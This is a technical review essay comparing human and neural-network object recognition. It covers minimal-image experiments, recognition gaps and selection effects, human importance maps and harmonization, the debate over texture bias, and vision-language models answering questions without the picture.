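A network's response to one picture doesn't affect its response to the next, so an experimenter can test it on every possible crop of a photograph. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) did this with 500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet. Each network labelled every possible square region of a given size, which took eight graphics processors about five minutes per photograph. An answer counted as right if the correct category was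 among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

The researchers then looked for squares where shifting the square by one pixel or shrinking its sides by two pixels switched the network between right and wrong. They called these squares fragile recognition images. Their loose definition requires at least one of the possible shifts or shrinks to flip the answer, and their strict definition requires all of them to. Squares that meet the strict definition for shrinking are the closest match to human minimal images, although they also include squares that the network gets wrong and then recognises once they shrink.

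ResNet's answer flipped most often. When the sides of the squares were a fifth of the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of shrinking flipped the answer for almost 8% of squares, and every way did so for about 0.4%. Even among squares four-fifths as wide as the photograph, at least one way of shrinking flipped the answer for almost 2%. People's minimal images are always small, so only the networks lose recognition while most of the picture is still in view.

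Other researchers had already shown that networks can change their answer when an object moves by a pixel. To see whether this explained the flips, Srivastava and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, some with wider pooling, which makes a feature's position matter less. They then moved a 12-pixel picture around on a black background. One-pixel moves changed the network's answer 75% of the time with narrow pooling and 10% of the time with the widest pooling. But when they shifted a 12-pixel crop within a larger picture, the answer still changed for about 65% of crops. Shifting a crop, unlike moving an object, adds a row of pixels on one side and removes a row on the other, and the network was apparently reacting to that change. Standard remedies, such as training on more crops, made fragile images rarer but left many.

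The changes affected people much less than the network. The researchers took 40 random pairs of crops, each with one crop that the network had labelled correctly and a slightly smaller one that it had not. Separate groups of 20 people sorted the two versions into ten broad categories, such as dog or boat. People's accuracy on the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56.

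The figure for humans may be mostly noise. If the average ignores which version people did better on, groups of 20 would differ a lot by chance. If 70% of people can recognise each version in a pair, for example, the two groups would differ by about 12 points on average.

Srivastava and colleagues also ran the networks on six of the pictures from 2016. They found 13.4 minimal images per picture for networks and 5.3 for people when comparing regions of the same size. The two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6% in every picture. People's minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the networks' were often mostly background.

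The difference in content is more informative than the numbers. The human search had fewer chances to find a minimal image because it tried only a few large reductions at each step, while the networks' search covered every position and removed two pixels at a time. The overlap measure is also strict because it compares exact positions. Two minimal images of the same eagle's head would not count as overlapping if they were a few pixels apart.

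### Networks trained on fragments

Ordinary networks learn from whole pictures, which is one objection to testing them on fragments. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) trained networks to work from fragments instead. They used grey pictures, 32 pixels wide and high, from ten categories, including airplanes, cats and trees. They trained sixteen networks, each for a different patch size from 32 pixels down to 2, to label a picture from the picture's single most informative patch.

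For 3,492 of the 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct category fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next, a difference of two pixels. But the drop came at different patch sizes in different pictures, so average accuracy declined smoothly as the patches shrank.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then looked for close equivalents of the human minimal images. They counted a patch as minimal if the network's confidence was at least 0.5 for the patch and below 0.5 for all nine patches inside it that were two pixels smaller. Pictures contained 51.5 minimal patches on average, or 20.6 without near-duplicates shifted by one pixel. Ullman and colleagues had found about 15 per picture in people. The network's confidence fell by 0.64 on average between a minimal patch and the best of its nine smaller versions.

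Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also tested their model on fragments that people had chosen, using the airplane and the eagle from 2016. Its confidence fell by only 0.11 on average, and never by more than 0.3. The model therefore had a small gap on people's minimal patches, despite its large gap on its own. They suggest that the model had the easier task, because it chose among ten categories while people had to name an object that could have been anything. It may therefore still have recognised the reduced versions that people could not. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the test used only two pictures, copied by hand from the 2016 paper.

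### A search modelled on the human one

Funke and colleagues followed the 2016 procedure more closely. They used the same 20% reductions and colour versions of the same pictures, and counted a crop as recognised if the network's confidence in the correct category was at least 0.5. Their network was BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from windows of 33 by 33 pixels. They chose it because, unlike standard networks, it can handle very small crops.

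BagNet-33 had an average recognition gap of 0.99. For the pair of glasses, its confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. Funke and colleagues compared each minimal crop with the best recognized of its reduced versions, whereas the 2016 study had used the worst, so their measure should have produced a smaller gap. They also found a large gap on ImageNet photographs.

Funke and colleagues dispute the 2016 conclusion that the models lacked features and processes critical for recognition. They argue that a network can be as sensitive as people to the loss of a small detail, but the details differ. They also object to the word "critical". People do poorly on the fragments that networks choose, so the same reasoning would imply that people lack features critical for recognition, which is plainly wrong. And if the missing processes were critical, networks could not recognise ordinary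 photographs as well as they do.

This argument defeats the claim that only people lose recognition abruptly. The difference in details remains, and Funke and colleagues accept it. It is unclear how far their result applies to other networks, because BagNet-33 cannot use the arrangement of parts more than 33 pixels apart. In many of the human pairs, recognition depended on how parts were arranged, such as whether two lines met at a horse's muzzle.

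Ordinary networks can use such arrangements. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, combined a network that detects small features with another that classifies pictures from them. When they shuffled the positions of the features, accuracy fell sharply for line drawings but much less for photographs of animals, which can be identified from their fur and skin. A steep drop in BagNet-33 therefore does not show that steep drops in other networks have the same causes.

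Only nine of the ten pictures from 2016 had a suitable ImageNet category, and BagNet-33 recognised just three of those nine confidently enough for the search to begin, compared with about 60% of the ImageNet photographs. At every step, the network search followed only the best crop, whereas the human search continued from every crop that enough people recognised. But Funke and colleagues got similar gaps when they let the network search consider every possible crop of a given size instead of the four corner crops.

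A bigger difficulty is that the human gap is a difference between shares of viewers, while the network gap is a difference in a single network's confidence. If every viewer lost recognition suddenly but at a slightly different size, the share of viewers who recognized the picture would still fall gradually, as the averages over pictures did in Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's experiment. A single network's confidence is not averaged over viewers, so its drop is not smoothed in this way.

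Confidence also depends on the scale of the network's scores, which has no counterpart in a count of viewers. With only two categories, a network's confidence in the correct one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the lead of its score over the other category's. In these terms, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.0002 means that the lead goes from about 9.2 to −8.5. If every score were a tenth as large, the network would give exactly the same answers, but its confidence would fall only from 0.72 to 0.30, a gap of 0.42. Funke and colleagues themselves note that networks of this kind tend to be overconfident. A fairer comparison would train many networks separately and count how many of them recognise each crop.

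The human figure of 0.71 also needs caution. According to Funke and colleagues, it averages only pairs in which more than 65% of viewers recognised the minimal image and fewer than 20% recognised the reduced version. Pairs chosen that way must have a gap of at least 0.45. In a summary of their study, Ullman and colleagues report an average drop of 0.57 from a minimal image to the least recognised of its five reduced versions.

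### How selection alone can create a gap

Across these experiments, the gap is large for whichever observer chose the fragments and small for the other.

| Experiment | Who chose the fragments | Gap for the observer that chose | Gap for the other observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman and colleagues | people | 0.71 | 0.14 (models) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | networks | 0.56 | 0.15 (people) |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, own patches | their model | 0.64 | not measured |
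| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, fragments from 2016 | people | | 0.11 (their model) |
| Funke and colleagues | BagNet-33 | 0.99 | not measured |

Selection can produce this pattern even if the observers are equally good. Suppose Ann and Bob each recognise any given crop half the time, independently of each other and of the crop's size. An experimenter shows Ann many pairs of crops, one larger and one smaller, and keeps only the quarter in which she recognises the larger crop and misses the smaller. Ann's gap on these pairs is 1 because they were selected using her answers. Bob recognises half of the larger crops and half of the smaller ones, so his gap is 0. Using Bob's answers to choose the pairs would reverse the two gaps.

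Averaging over many viewers removes most of this effect. Suppose $n$ people judge each crop, every crop is recognisable to half of all people, and the experimenter keeps the pairs in which at least half the viewers recognise the larger crop and fewer than half recognise the smaller. For all but very small groups, chance alone produces a gap of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.15 for 30 viewers and 0.08 for 100. Picking the least recognised of five reduced versions, as in 2016, raises the figure for 30 viewers to about 0.22.

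The human gaps of 0.57 and 0.71 are much larger than that. A group is very unlikely to score below the 20% cutoff by chance. If half of all people can recognise a crop, a group of 30 will score below 20% only about once in 6,000 tries. The steep drops in people's recognition also reappeared when Gruber and colleagues tested new viewers, so they are real.

Repeating the test cannot remove the effect for a network, however, because a network gives the same answer every time. If two networks each recognised half of all crops, with no relation between the two halves, choosing pairs by one network's answers would again give that network a gap of 1 and the other a gap of 0. Using 30 different people averages out such individual quirks and leaves the fragments that people agree about, whereas a search with one network keeps all of that network's quirks.

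A small recognition gap on fragments chosen by another observer shows that the two observers lose recognition at different points. To conclude more than that, we need to know how well one network recognizes fragments chosen by another. If it also does badly, people's poor results on those fragments are not evidence of a special difference between people and networks.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

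Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made nearly that comparison, using scattered pixels instead of crops. Their method repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, until none are left. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they kept the 5% of each photograph's pixels that were hidden last, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to a neutral grey.

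The result looks like scattered dots to a person. One of the networks labelled 94.8% of these pictures correctly, almost the same as its score on whole photographs. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who saw 100 of the selected pictures got 19.2% right on average, although people recognise about 94% of the whole photographs. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a category where people see nothing relevant.

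They then gave the same pictures to other networks. A network of the same design, trained separately on the same photographs, got 25.8% right, and two networks of other designs got 29.2% and 27.5%. These scores are much closer to the 19.2% that people got right than to the 94.8% scored by the network that had chosen the pixels. The human and network scores are not exactly comparable, because people saw a smaller set of pictures, drawn from three networks. But failure on another observer's fragments does not by itself show a lack of critical features, since a network can fail on fragments chosen by another network of the same design and training.

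The chosen pixels are also easy to overinterpret, because the network may rely on other evidence when it sees the whole photograph. Two versions of the search found pixels in different places, and one network's pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties. Carter and colleagues found similar sets of pixels in ImageNet photographs, where a network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. In a pizza photograph, those pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. A network that can recognise a pizza photograph from the plate might also mistake other round things on tables for pizza, which is a reason to test it on them.

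Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each photograph, to show that these pixels contain real information about the categories. The networks labelled new photographs, reduced in the same way, with 92% to 95% accuracy. The selection itself could have revealed the category, because the search kept the pixels that best supported the original network's answer, which was usually right. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels, where the selection could not reveal the category, reached about 50%. That is still five times the accuracy of guessing, so even a small random sample of pixels contains a good deal of information about the category.

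Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing reduced overinterpretation. The networks then needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. One network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary photographs, but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs degraded by things like noise and blur.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) produced a similar mismatch by heavily altering pictures, instead of hiding parts of them, while keeping one network's answer correct. It used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, as a stand-in for human viewers. On the most heavily altered ImageNet pictures, the original network was still right every time, while CLIP was right 33% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With random noise of the same strength, CLIP was right 61% of the time. As with the scattered pixels, the pictures were made using one network and tested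 on a different observer, so CLIP's failure does not by itself show how people and networks differ.

### Minimal videos

Experimenters can reduce a video by removing frames as well as by cropping and blurring. In *Minimal videos* (2020), Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman started with 18 short clips of people doing things like rowing, mopping or playing the violin. They reduced each clip to two to five small grey frames, taken about half a second apart and shown in a loop. They then searched as in 2016, testing each version on 30 new viewers, but also tried dropping single frames. Viewers had to name both the object and the action.

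The search found 20 minimal videos, each two frames long and about 20 pixels wide. On average, 71% of viewers recognised them. Cropping or blurring them once more reduced this to 28%, and removing one frame reduced it to 16%. In the mopping video, 69% of viewers recognised the two frames in motion, but only 3% and 6% recognised the frames shown separately.

Removing a frame takes away part of the picture as well as the movement. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed both frames side by side, without motion. Recognition was 27%, not reliably better than the 21% for the more recognisable of the two frames, so people needed the movement. In the examples tested, people could also recognise a single frame when it showed a larger area, and a cropped video when it had one more frame, so more of one kind of information could make up for less of the other.

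The researchers compared people with two networks on videos of rowing. C3D processes several frames together, while VGG19 processes one at a time. Both networks had extra training on minimal videos. When the videos were reduced by cropping or blurring, the recognition gap was 0.63 for people, 0.34 for VGG19 and 0.02 for C3D, so the network that could use movement behaved less like people. When a frame was removed, the human gap was 0.68. The paper gives two incompatible figures for C3D in this case, 0.37 and 0.78, so it is unclear whether C3D was less sensitive to missing movement than people were.

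The comparison has the same weakness as the one in 2016, because the researchers had picked test videos with a large gap in human recognition. In a further test, they collected 30 clips that C3D had wrongly accepted as rowing, and people rejected all of them. This test was flawed in the opposite direction, because C3D was bound to do badly on clips chosen for its mistakes.

### Minimal-image tests since 2025

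Newer networks have rarely been tested this way. The only minimal-image experiment of 2025 or 2026 appears to be *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026), which also uses video. It used 36 clips that people had filmed in their kitchens with a camera on their head or body. More than 4,000 people described the action in ever smaller crops. The network was Side4Video, which had trained on about 67,000 other kitchen clips. It is built on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others.

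For the 14 kinds of action, such as "pour" or "close", human recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points between a minimal crop and its reduced versions. The change in the network's confidence ranged from a 2-point rise to a 19-point drop, and for 12 of the 14 actions any drop was under 6 points.

Two things besides gradual recognition could explain these small numbers. The researchers chose the crops using people's answers, and the network's confidence may already have been too low to fall much. To match the network to people, they set a separate confidence threshold for each action, and for "put" a confidence of 0.15 was enough to count as recognition. For "serve" the average change was zero, with almost no variation between crops, which is what we would expect if the network's confidence was near zero throughout. For half of the clips, a different network's top five guesses had not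 included the right action, so some of these clips were probably hard for this network too.

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues measured how much of the handled object, the hands and the surroundings stayed in view after each crop. When people stopped recognising an action, the crop had removed an average of 24% of the object in use. When the network went from right to wrong, the crop had removed 14.4% of it, nearly the same as the 13.7% removed when its answer stayed right. The network's failures were more closely associated with the loss of surrounding objects and general visual detail. In one clip, a further crop left less than 2% of the handled object visible, and the network's confidence in "put" rose from 39% to 56%. These results suggest that the network relied more on the kitchen than on the object in use. The choice of crops affects this analysis less because it does not depend on a gap.

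The network also went from wrong to right 257 times as the crops got smaller, and from right to wrong 866 times. People could not show such recoveries because the search stopped testing a crop once people failed to recognise it.

The researchers also cut each minimal clip into five blocks and shuffled the blocks. Most people could still recognise 129 of the 474 shuffled clips, while the network recognised 48.

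For still pictures, *DD-CAM* (2026) computes minimal sufficient sets for vision transformers as well as older networks. Each set consists of pieces of the network's internal description of a picture, and removing any one piece changes the network's answer. The method is meant to explain a network's decisions, not to compare them with people's, so it doesn't measure a recognition gap.

Nobody appears to have published a minimal-image search with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures in words. The closest recent tests use other kinds of difficult picture, and their results are mixed. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether these models can combine scattered local cues into a whole. On one set of 60 questions, two people averaged 67% and three models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 18% and 30%, although the best model beat people on one of the twelve question types.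 *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tests recognition of an object while other visual content competes with it. People were right 69.9% of the time, gpt-6-luna 51.6% and gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%. Neither test cuts a picture down step by step, so they cannot show whether these models lose recognition suddenly, or on which fragments.

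## 2013 to 2026: human importance maps set against hundreds of networks

The searches for minimal images compared people and networks on a few dozen pictures at most. To compare them on many thousands of photographs, researchers stopped controlling what people saw and asked them to choose the useful parts. The choices for each picture form a human importance map, which scores each part by how often people chose it.

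### From random holes to chosen ones

Deng, Krause and Li (2013), in *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition*, borrowed the name and basic idea of Bubbles for an online game about birds. The player sees example photographs of two similar species, then a grey, blurred photograph of a bird from one of them. Each click on the blurred picture reveals a small circle in full detail. In one version of the scoring, a right answer earns 100 points, minus a penalty for the area revealed, a wrong answer loses 300, and players can skip a picture without penalty. Guessing therefore raises a player's expected score only if they are more than 75% sure, or 86% sure once they have revealed enough to halve the reward.

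Paid workers played 90,659 rounds and named the right species in 71% of them. In more than 90% of the successful rounds, they revealed less than a tenth of the box around the bird. They revealed different places depending on which species they were comparing. To tell a common tern from a herring gull, they often revealed the black patch on its head. They chose that patch less often when the alternative was an Arctic tern, which differs from a common tern in the tip of its beak and the length of its tail.

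Deng and colleagues used the circles to help a computer recognise birds. They turned each circle into a detector that searched new photographs for a similar pattern. The program correctly identified 32.8% of birds from 200 species with the players' circles, and 26.5% with randomly placed ones. The players had evidently found more informative places than average.

Kim and colleagues adapted the blurred picture into BubbleView, a cheap substitute for eye tracking. People click around a photograph, chart or web page while they describe it or simply look at it, with no right answer to find. In ten experiments, the clicks approximated where people's eyes rest. Clicking is slower than looking, though, and the researchers say the method measures what people consciously choose to examine.

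The largest collection of human importance maps comes from ClickMe, a game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues built for *Learning what and where to attend* (2018). The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts that best identify the object. A network then classifies the object using only the painted parts. The sooner the right category is among the network's top five, the more points the player earns. The player earns nothing if this takes more than seven seconds, as it did in 47% of rounds.

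1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 per photograph. They nearly always marked the faces of animals, even of snakes, and favoured the fronts of vehicles.

### What a click records

A Bubbles image records which regions helped people answer correctly. A ClickMe player knows the answer before the round begins and sees the whole photograph throughout, so the map records which parts the player thinks are useful, and people can be wrong about that. For example, few observers of the illusory squares would have clicked on the blank space between the discs, although noise there influenced their answers.

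The bird game keeps more of the original logic, since the player has to work out the species. A successful round shows that the revealed circles, together with the blurred outline, were enough to identify it. But the player may have inspected some of those circles and found them useless.

ClickMe players might also have learned which parts the network responded to, instead of marking the parts they would use themselves. Linsley and colleagues checked for this by comparing ClickMe's maps with those from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game in which the partner was a second person. The maps were strongly correlated for the few hundred photographs used in both games, so the network partner probably had little influence.

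### Showing people only the marked regions

To test whether the marked regions were useful, Linsley and colleagues showed 120 people masked versions of 80 new pictures, half of which contained an animal. People had 550 milliseconds to say whether they saw one. The masks revealed between 1% and 100% of the important regions, starting with the most important, and a scrambled pattern covered everything else. The regions came from ClickMe for half the participants and from Salicon for the rest. Salicon is a collection of maps based on the mouse movements of people who explored pictures without a particular task.

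People reached their best accuracy with the ClickMe masks when 40% of the marked area was visible, which was 6% of the picture, but with the Salicon masks they reached it only when they saw the whole picture.

The parts that players marked are therefore sufficient for spotting an animal quickly. As with the control experiment of 2001, this doesn't show that people rely on all of those parts, or only on those parts, when they see the whole picture. The comparison with Salicon is also a fairly weak test, because someone who explores a picture freely may look at a sign or a bright object beside the animal, while a ClickMe player concentrates on the animal. A stricter control would have shown people equally large pieces of the animal that players had left unmarked.

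### Eighty-four networks and one kind of map

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. They needed a method that worked on every network without special settings, so they used the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's score for a category changes as that pixel changes.

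They compared each network's map with the average human map for the same photograph using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the points of each map by importance and correlates the two sets of ranks. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. To measure how well people agreed with one another, they repeatedly split the players into two random halves and correlated the halves' maps, which gave an average of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by 0.66 and called the result its alignment with people.

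DenseNet121 agreed best with the human maps, scoring 38%, a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 22% on agreement. BagNet-33, the network with the very large recognition gap, had about the same agreement score with 63% accuracy.

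Dividing by 0.66 makes the networks' scores somewhat too high, because each half of the players produces a noisier map than all of them together. If the players' errors are independent, a network that perfectly predicted what people agree on would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the full average. Dividing by 0.89 instead would give DenseNet121 a score of 28%. The change scales every network's score equally, so their order stays the same.

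A control raises more serious doubts. The average of all the ClickMe maps is a blob near the centre, probably because most ImageNet photographs have their object there. Fel and colleagues used this blob to predict the human map for every photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks did better. Yet the networks recognised most of the photographs, which a fixed blob cannot do. Either half of the networks rely on very different evidence from people, or a gradient map is a poor record of the evidence a network relies on.

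### Training a network to match human maps

Fel and colleagues also used the human maps to train networks, a method they call harmonization. During training, a network normally adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its labels are. Harmonization adds a penalty for gradient maps that differ from human ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2.$$

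Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the network doesn't have to match people's imprecise clicks pixel by pixel. The function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, the last term discourages large weights $\theta_k$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

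For example, suppose a picture has four regions and people marked only the last, so the human map is (0, 0, 0, 4). After $z$ and the plus sign, it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73). A network that is equally sensitive to the last two regions has the map (0, 0, 2, 2), which becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). The penalty is the distance between the two transformed maps, about 1.24. Doubling every value in the network's original map would not change the penalty. The network can reduce it only by becoming less sensitive to the third region relative to the fourth.

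The researchers harmonized four networks. The biggest change was in a vision transformer, whose alignment with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%. It also became about 4% more accurate at labelling ImageNet photographs.

A network trained to produce human-like gradient maps will do well on a test of gradient maps, so Fel and colleagues added a test with masks. They asked 199 people to decide very quickly whether a picture showed an animal when only part of the region marked in Clicktionary was visible, and gave the same masked pictures to the networks. As more of the region appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, while the ordinary transformer needed more of it to be visible.

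This is better evidence that harmonization changes how a network recognises objects, because its training did not require it to respond to masks as people do. But the harmonized network might simply have been less disrupted by the scrambled background around the visible part, since networks can react strongly to whatever replaces the hidden parts of an image.

In the same test, agreement with the human maps predicted little of a network's behaviour. Among the ordinary networks, agreement with the ClickMe maps correlated at 0.51 with agreement on the masked pictures, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Agreement with the Clicktionary maps correlated at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though the masks came from Clicktionary.

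### Agreement that rises and then falls

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from a public library that covers about a decade of computer vision. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply among the most accurate networks. The best match was a ResNet given adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes chosen to make it fail. Its maps captured about 50% of the variation in the human maps.

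The researchers found similar reversals when they used networks to predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a brain area involved in recognising objects. In one set of recordings, predictions improved as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse. These results don't depend on gradient maps, so they are independent evidence that the most accurate networks have become less like primates in some way. They don't show which parts of a photograph the networks use.

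Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks rely on things people ignore, such as background textures and watermarks. Adversarial training offers another explanation for the position of the peak. It teaches a network not to change its answer when pixels change slightly, and the gradient measures this sensitivity, so the training acts directly on the quantity the maps display. In his thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) links robustness to maps that agree with people, especially in networks designed so that their output cannot change faster than the input. The ResNet at the peak may use more human-like evidence, or its gradients may just be less noisy.

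Comparing hundreds of existing networks also makes it hard to tell what causes the trend, because they differ in design, size and training all at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the design and the training pictures the same and varied only what the network had to learn. Discriminative training teaches a network to label pictures. Generative training teaches it which pictures are likely to occur at all. One set of category scores $f_k(x)$ can serve both purposes:

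$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The first formula gives the probability of label $y$ for picture $x$, and the second gives the relative probability of the picture itself. Adding 5 to all of a picture's scores leaves its label probabilities unchanged but makes the picture about 148 times as likely. Both kinds of training can therefore shape the same network without separate parts.

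The researchers trained eleven versions, raising the weight on generative training, $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at 0.3 and lower at both extremes. The low score at 1 is expected, because that version never learned the labels. The improvement from 0 to 0.3 shows that the training goal can affect agreement even when the design and the pictures stay the same.

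The best value of $\alpha$ was higher for the other five tests of human-likeness. For example, it was 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks and about 0.8 for matching which pictures people are unsure about. The network that best matches people on where to look may therefore not be the most human-like in other ways.

The papers from 2018, 2022, 2025 and 2026 all use the ClickMe maps and share an author, Thomas Serre, so these results are not fully independent.

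### Would another kind of map show the same trend?

A gradient map shows the effect of changing each pixel slightly, while a mask-based map shows the effect of hiding it. For a linear network, the gradient map depends only on the weights, like a classification image. The same network's map from random masks also depends on the picture, like a Bubbles image.

The two kinds of network map can disagree completely when evidence is redundant. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is

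$$\min(1,\; h + t) + 0.05\,c,$$

where $h$, $t$ and $c$ are 1 when the head, the tail and the carpet are fully visible and 0 when they are hidden. In the complete photograph, $h + t$ is 2, so dimming the head or the tail a little makes no difference. The gradient for both is zero, and the gradient map shows only the carpet. If masks instead show each region half the time, revealing the head raises the average score by 0.5, revealing the tail does the same, and revealing the carpet raises it by 0.05. Someone who compared the gradient map with people's clicks would conclude that the network ignores the cat.

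If more accurate networks have learned more redundant evidence, their gradient maps could match human maps less closely even though they rely on the object as much as less accurate networks do. The published comparisons do not rule this out. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so the fine speckle typical of gradient maps doesn't explain it. But they did not repeat the analysis for all 84 networks with another attribution method.

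They also tried one other kind of map on two vision transformers. A method called attention rollout tracks how much the patches of a picture draw on one another and combines the results from all the layers into a single map. The correlation with the human maps was 0.38 for the harmonized transformer and 0.393 for the ordinary one, so the large benefit of harmonization did not appear with this method. The ordinary transformer also did at least as well by this measure as DenseNet121, the best of the 84 networks, had done with gradients.

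Fel and colleagues take this to mean that harmonization changes how the transformer combines information into a decision, not where it directs its attention. The test with masked animals gives that reading some support. A simpler possibility is that a penalty on gradient maps mostly improves gradient maps. In either case, ranking networks by how human-like their maps are could give quite different results with another mapping method. The 2025 and 2026 papers do not settle the matter because both also rely on gradients. The first smooths them, and the second passes them through the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds the picture.

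Fel reports that when people used attribution maps to understand networks in realistic settings, the maps helped them notice biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

### Do networks prefer texture?

One popular account of how people and networks differ concerns the kind of feature they use rather than its location in the image. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. People usually named the shape, and ImageNet networks usually named the texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, are biased towards texture.

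Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out several problems with that experiment. The "texture" often included colours and recognisable pieces of the second object. The texture also covered the background, so there was more of it than of the shape. People answered by clicking icons of each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

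Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making shape and texture compete. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, or took away colour. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted the altered pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each kept.

| Observer | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
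|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet lost most of its accuracy when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like it rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and that the earlier experiment made this look like a preference for texture.

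The figures only partly support the paper's title. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. The comparison between columns is also uneven, because by the paper's measures, with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore appear to depend more on shape only because the experimenters removed more of it.

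The older experiment measured which cue determines a network's answer when two cues conflict, and the newer one measured how much a network's performance drops when one cue is weakened. A network could rely on texture when the cues conflict and still perform fairly well without it, just as an observer can prefer to use a cat's head and still recognise the cat from its tail.

Comparing the networks is more useful here than arguing over the word "bias". Better training brought the same ResNet design much closer to people, and CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest. ConvNeXt also resembled people more than the basic ResNet did in every column, although a network from the same family had scored only 22% when Fel and colleagues compared gradient maps. Newer networks can evidently become more human-like in handling damaged pictures while their gradient maps become less human-like.

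### Answers given without a picture

Vision-language models create another difficulty for tests that hide part of an image, because they also receive a written question and may answer it correctly without using the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, questions from six standard tests of visual understanding but left out the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described details of the missing picture as if they had seen it.

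Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary guessing. On questions with four possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time with the picture would keep 42% of that accuracy by guessing at random without it. The models did much better than random guessing. A model can also work out the answer from the wording of a question, general knowledge and regularities in how people write test questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models of the time and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

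Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the regions people mark are enough for such a model. It answers 80% of questions correctly with the full pictures and 70% when only the marked regions are visible. It seems to have kept almost nine-tenths of its ability. If it also answers 60% correctly with no picture at all, the picture adds only 20 percentage points, and the marked regions supply half of them:

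$$\frac{70 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.5.$$

If accuracy without a picture were 70%, the marked regions would have contributed nothing. Accuracy with masked pictures would be the same in both cases, so the experimenter needs the no-picture result to tell the cases apart.

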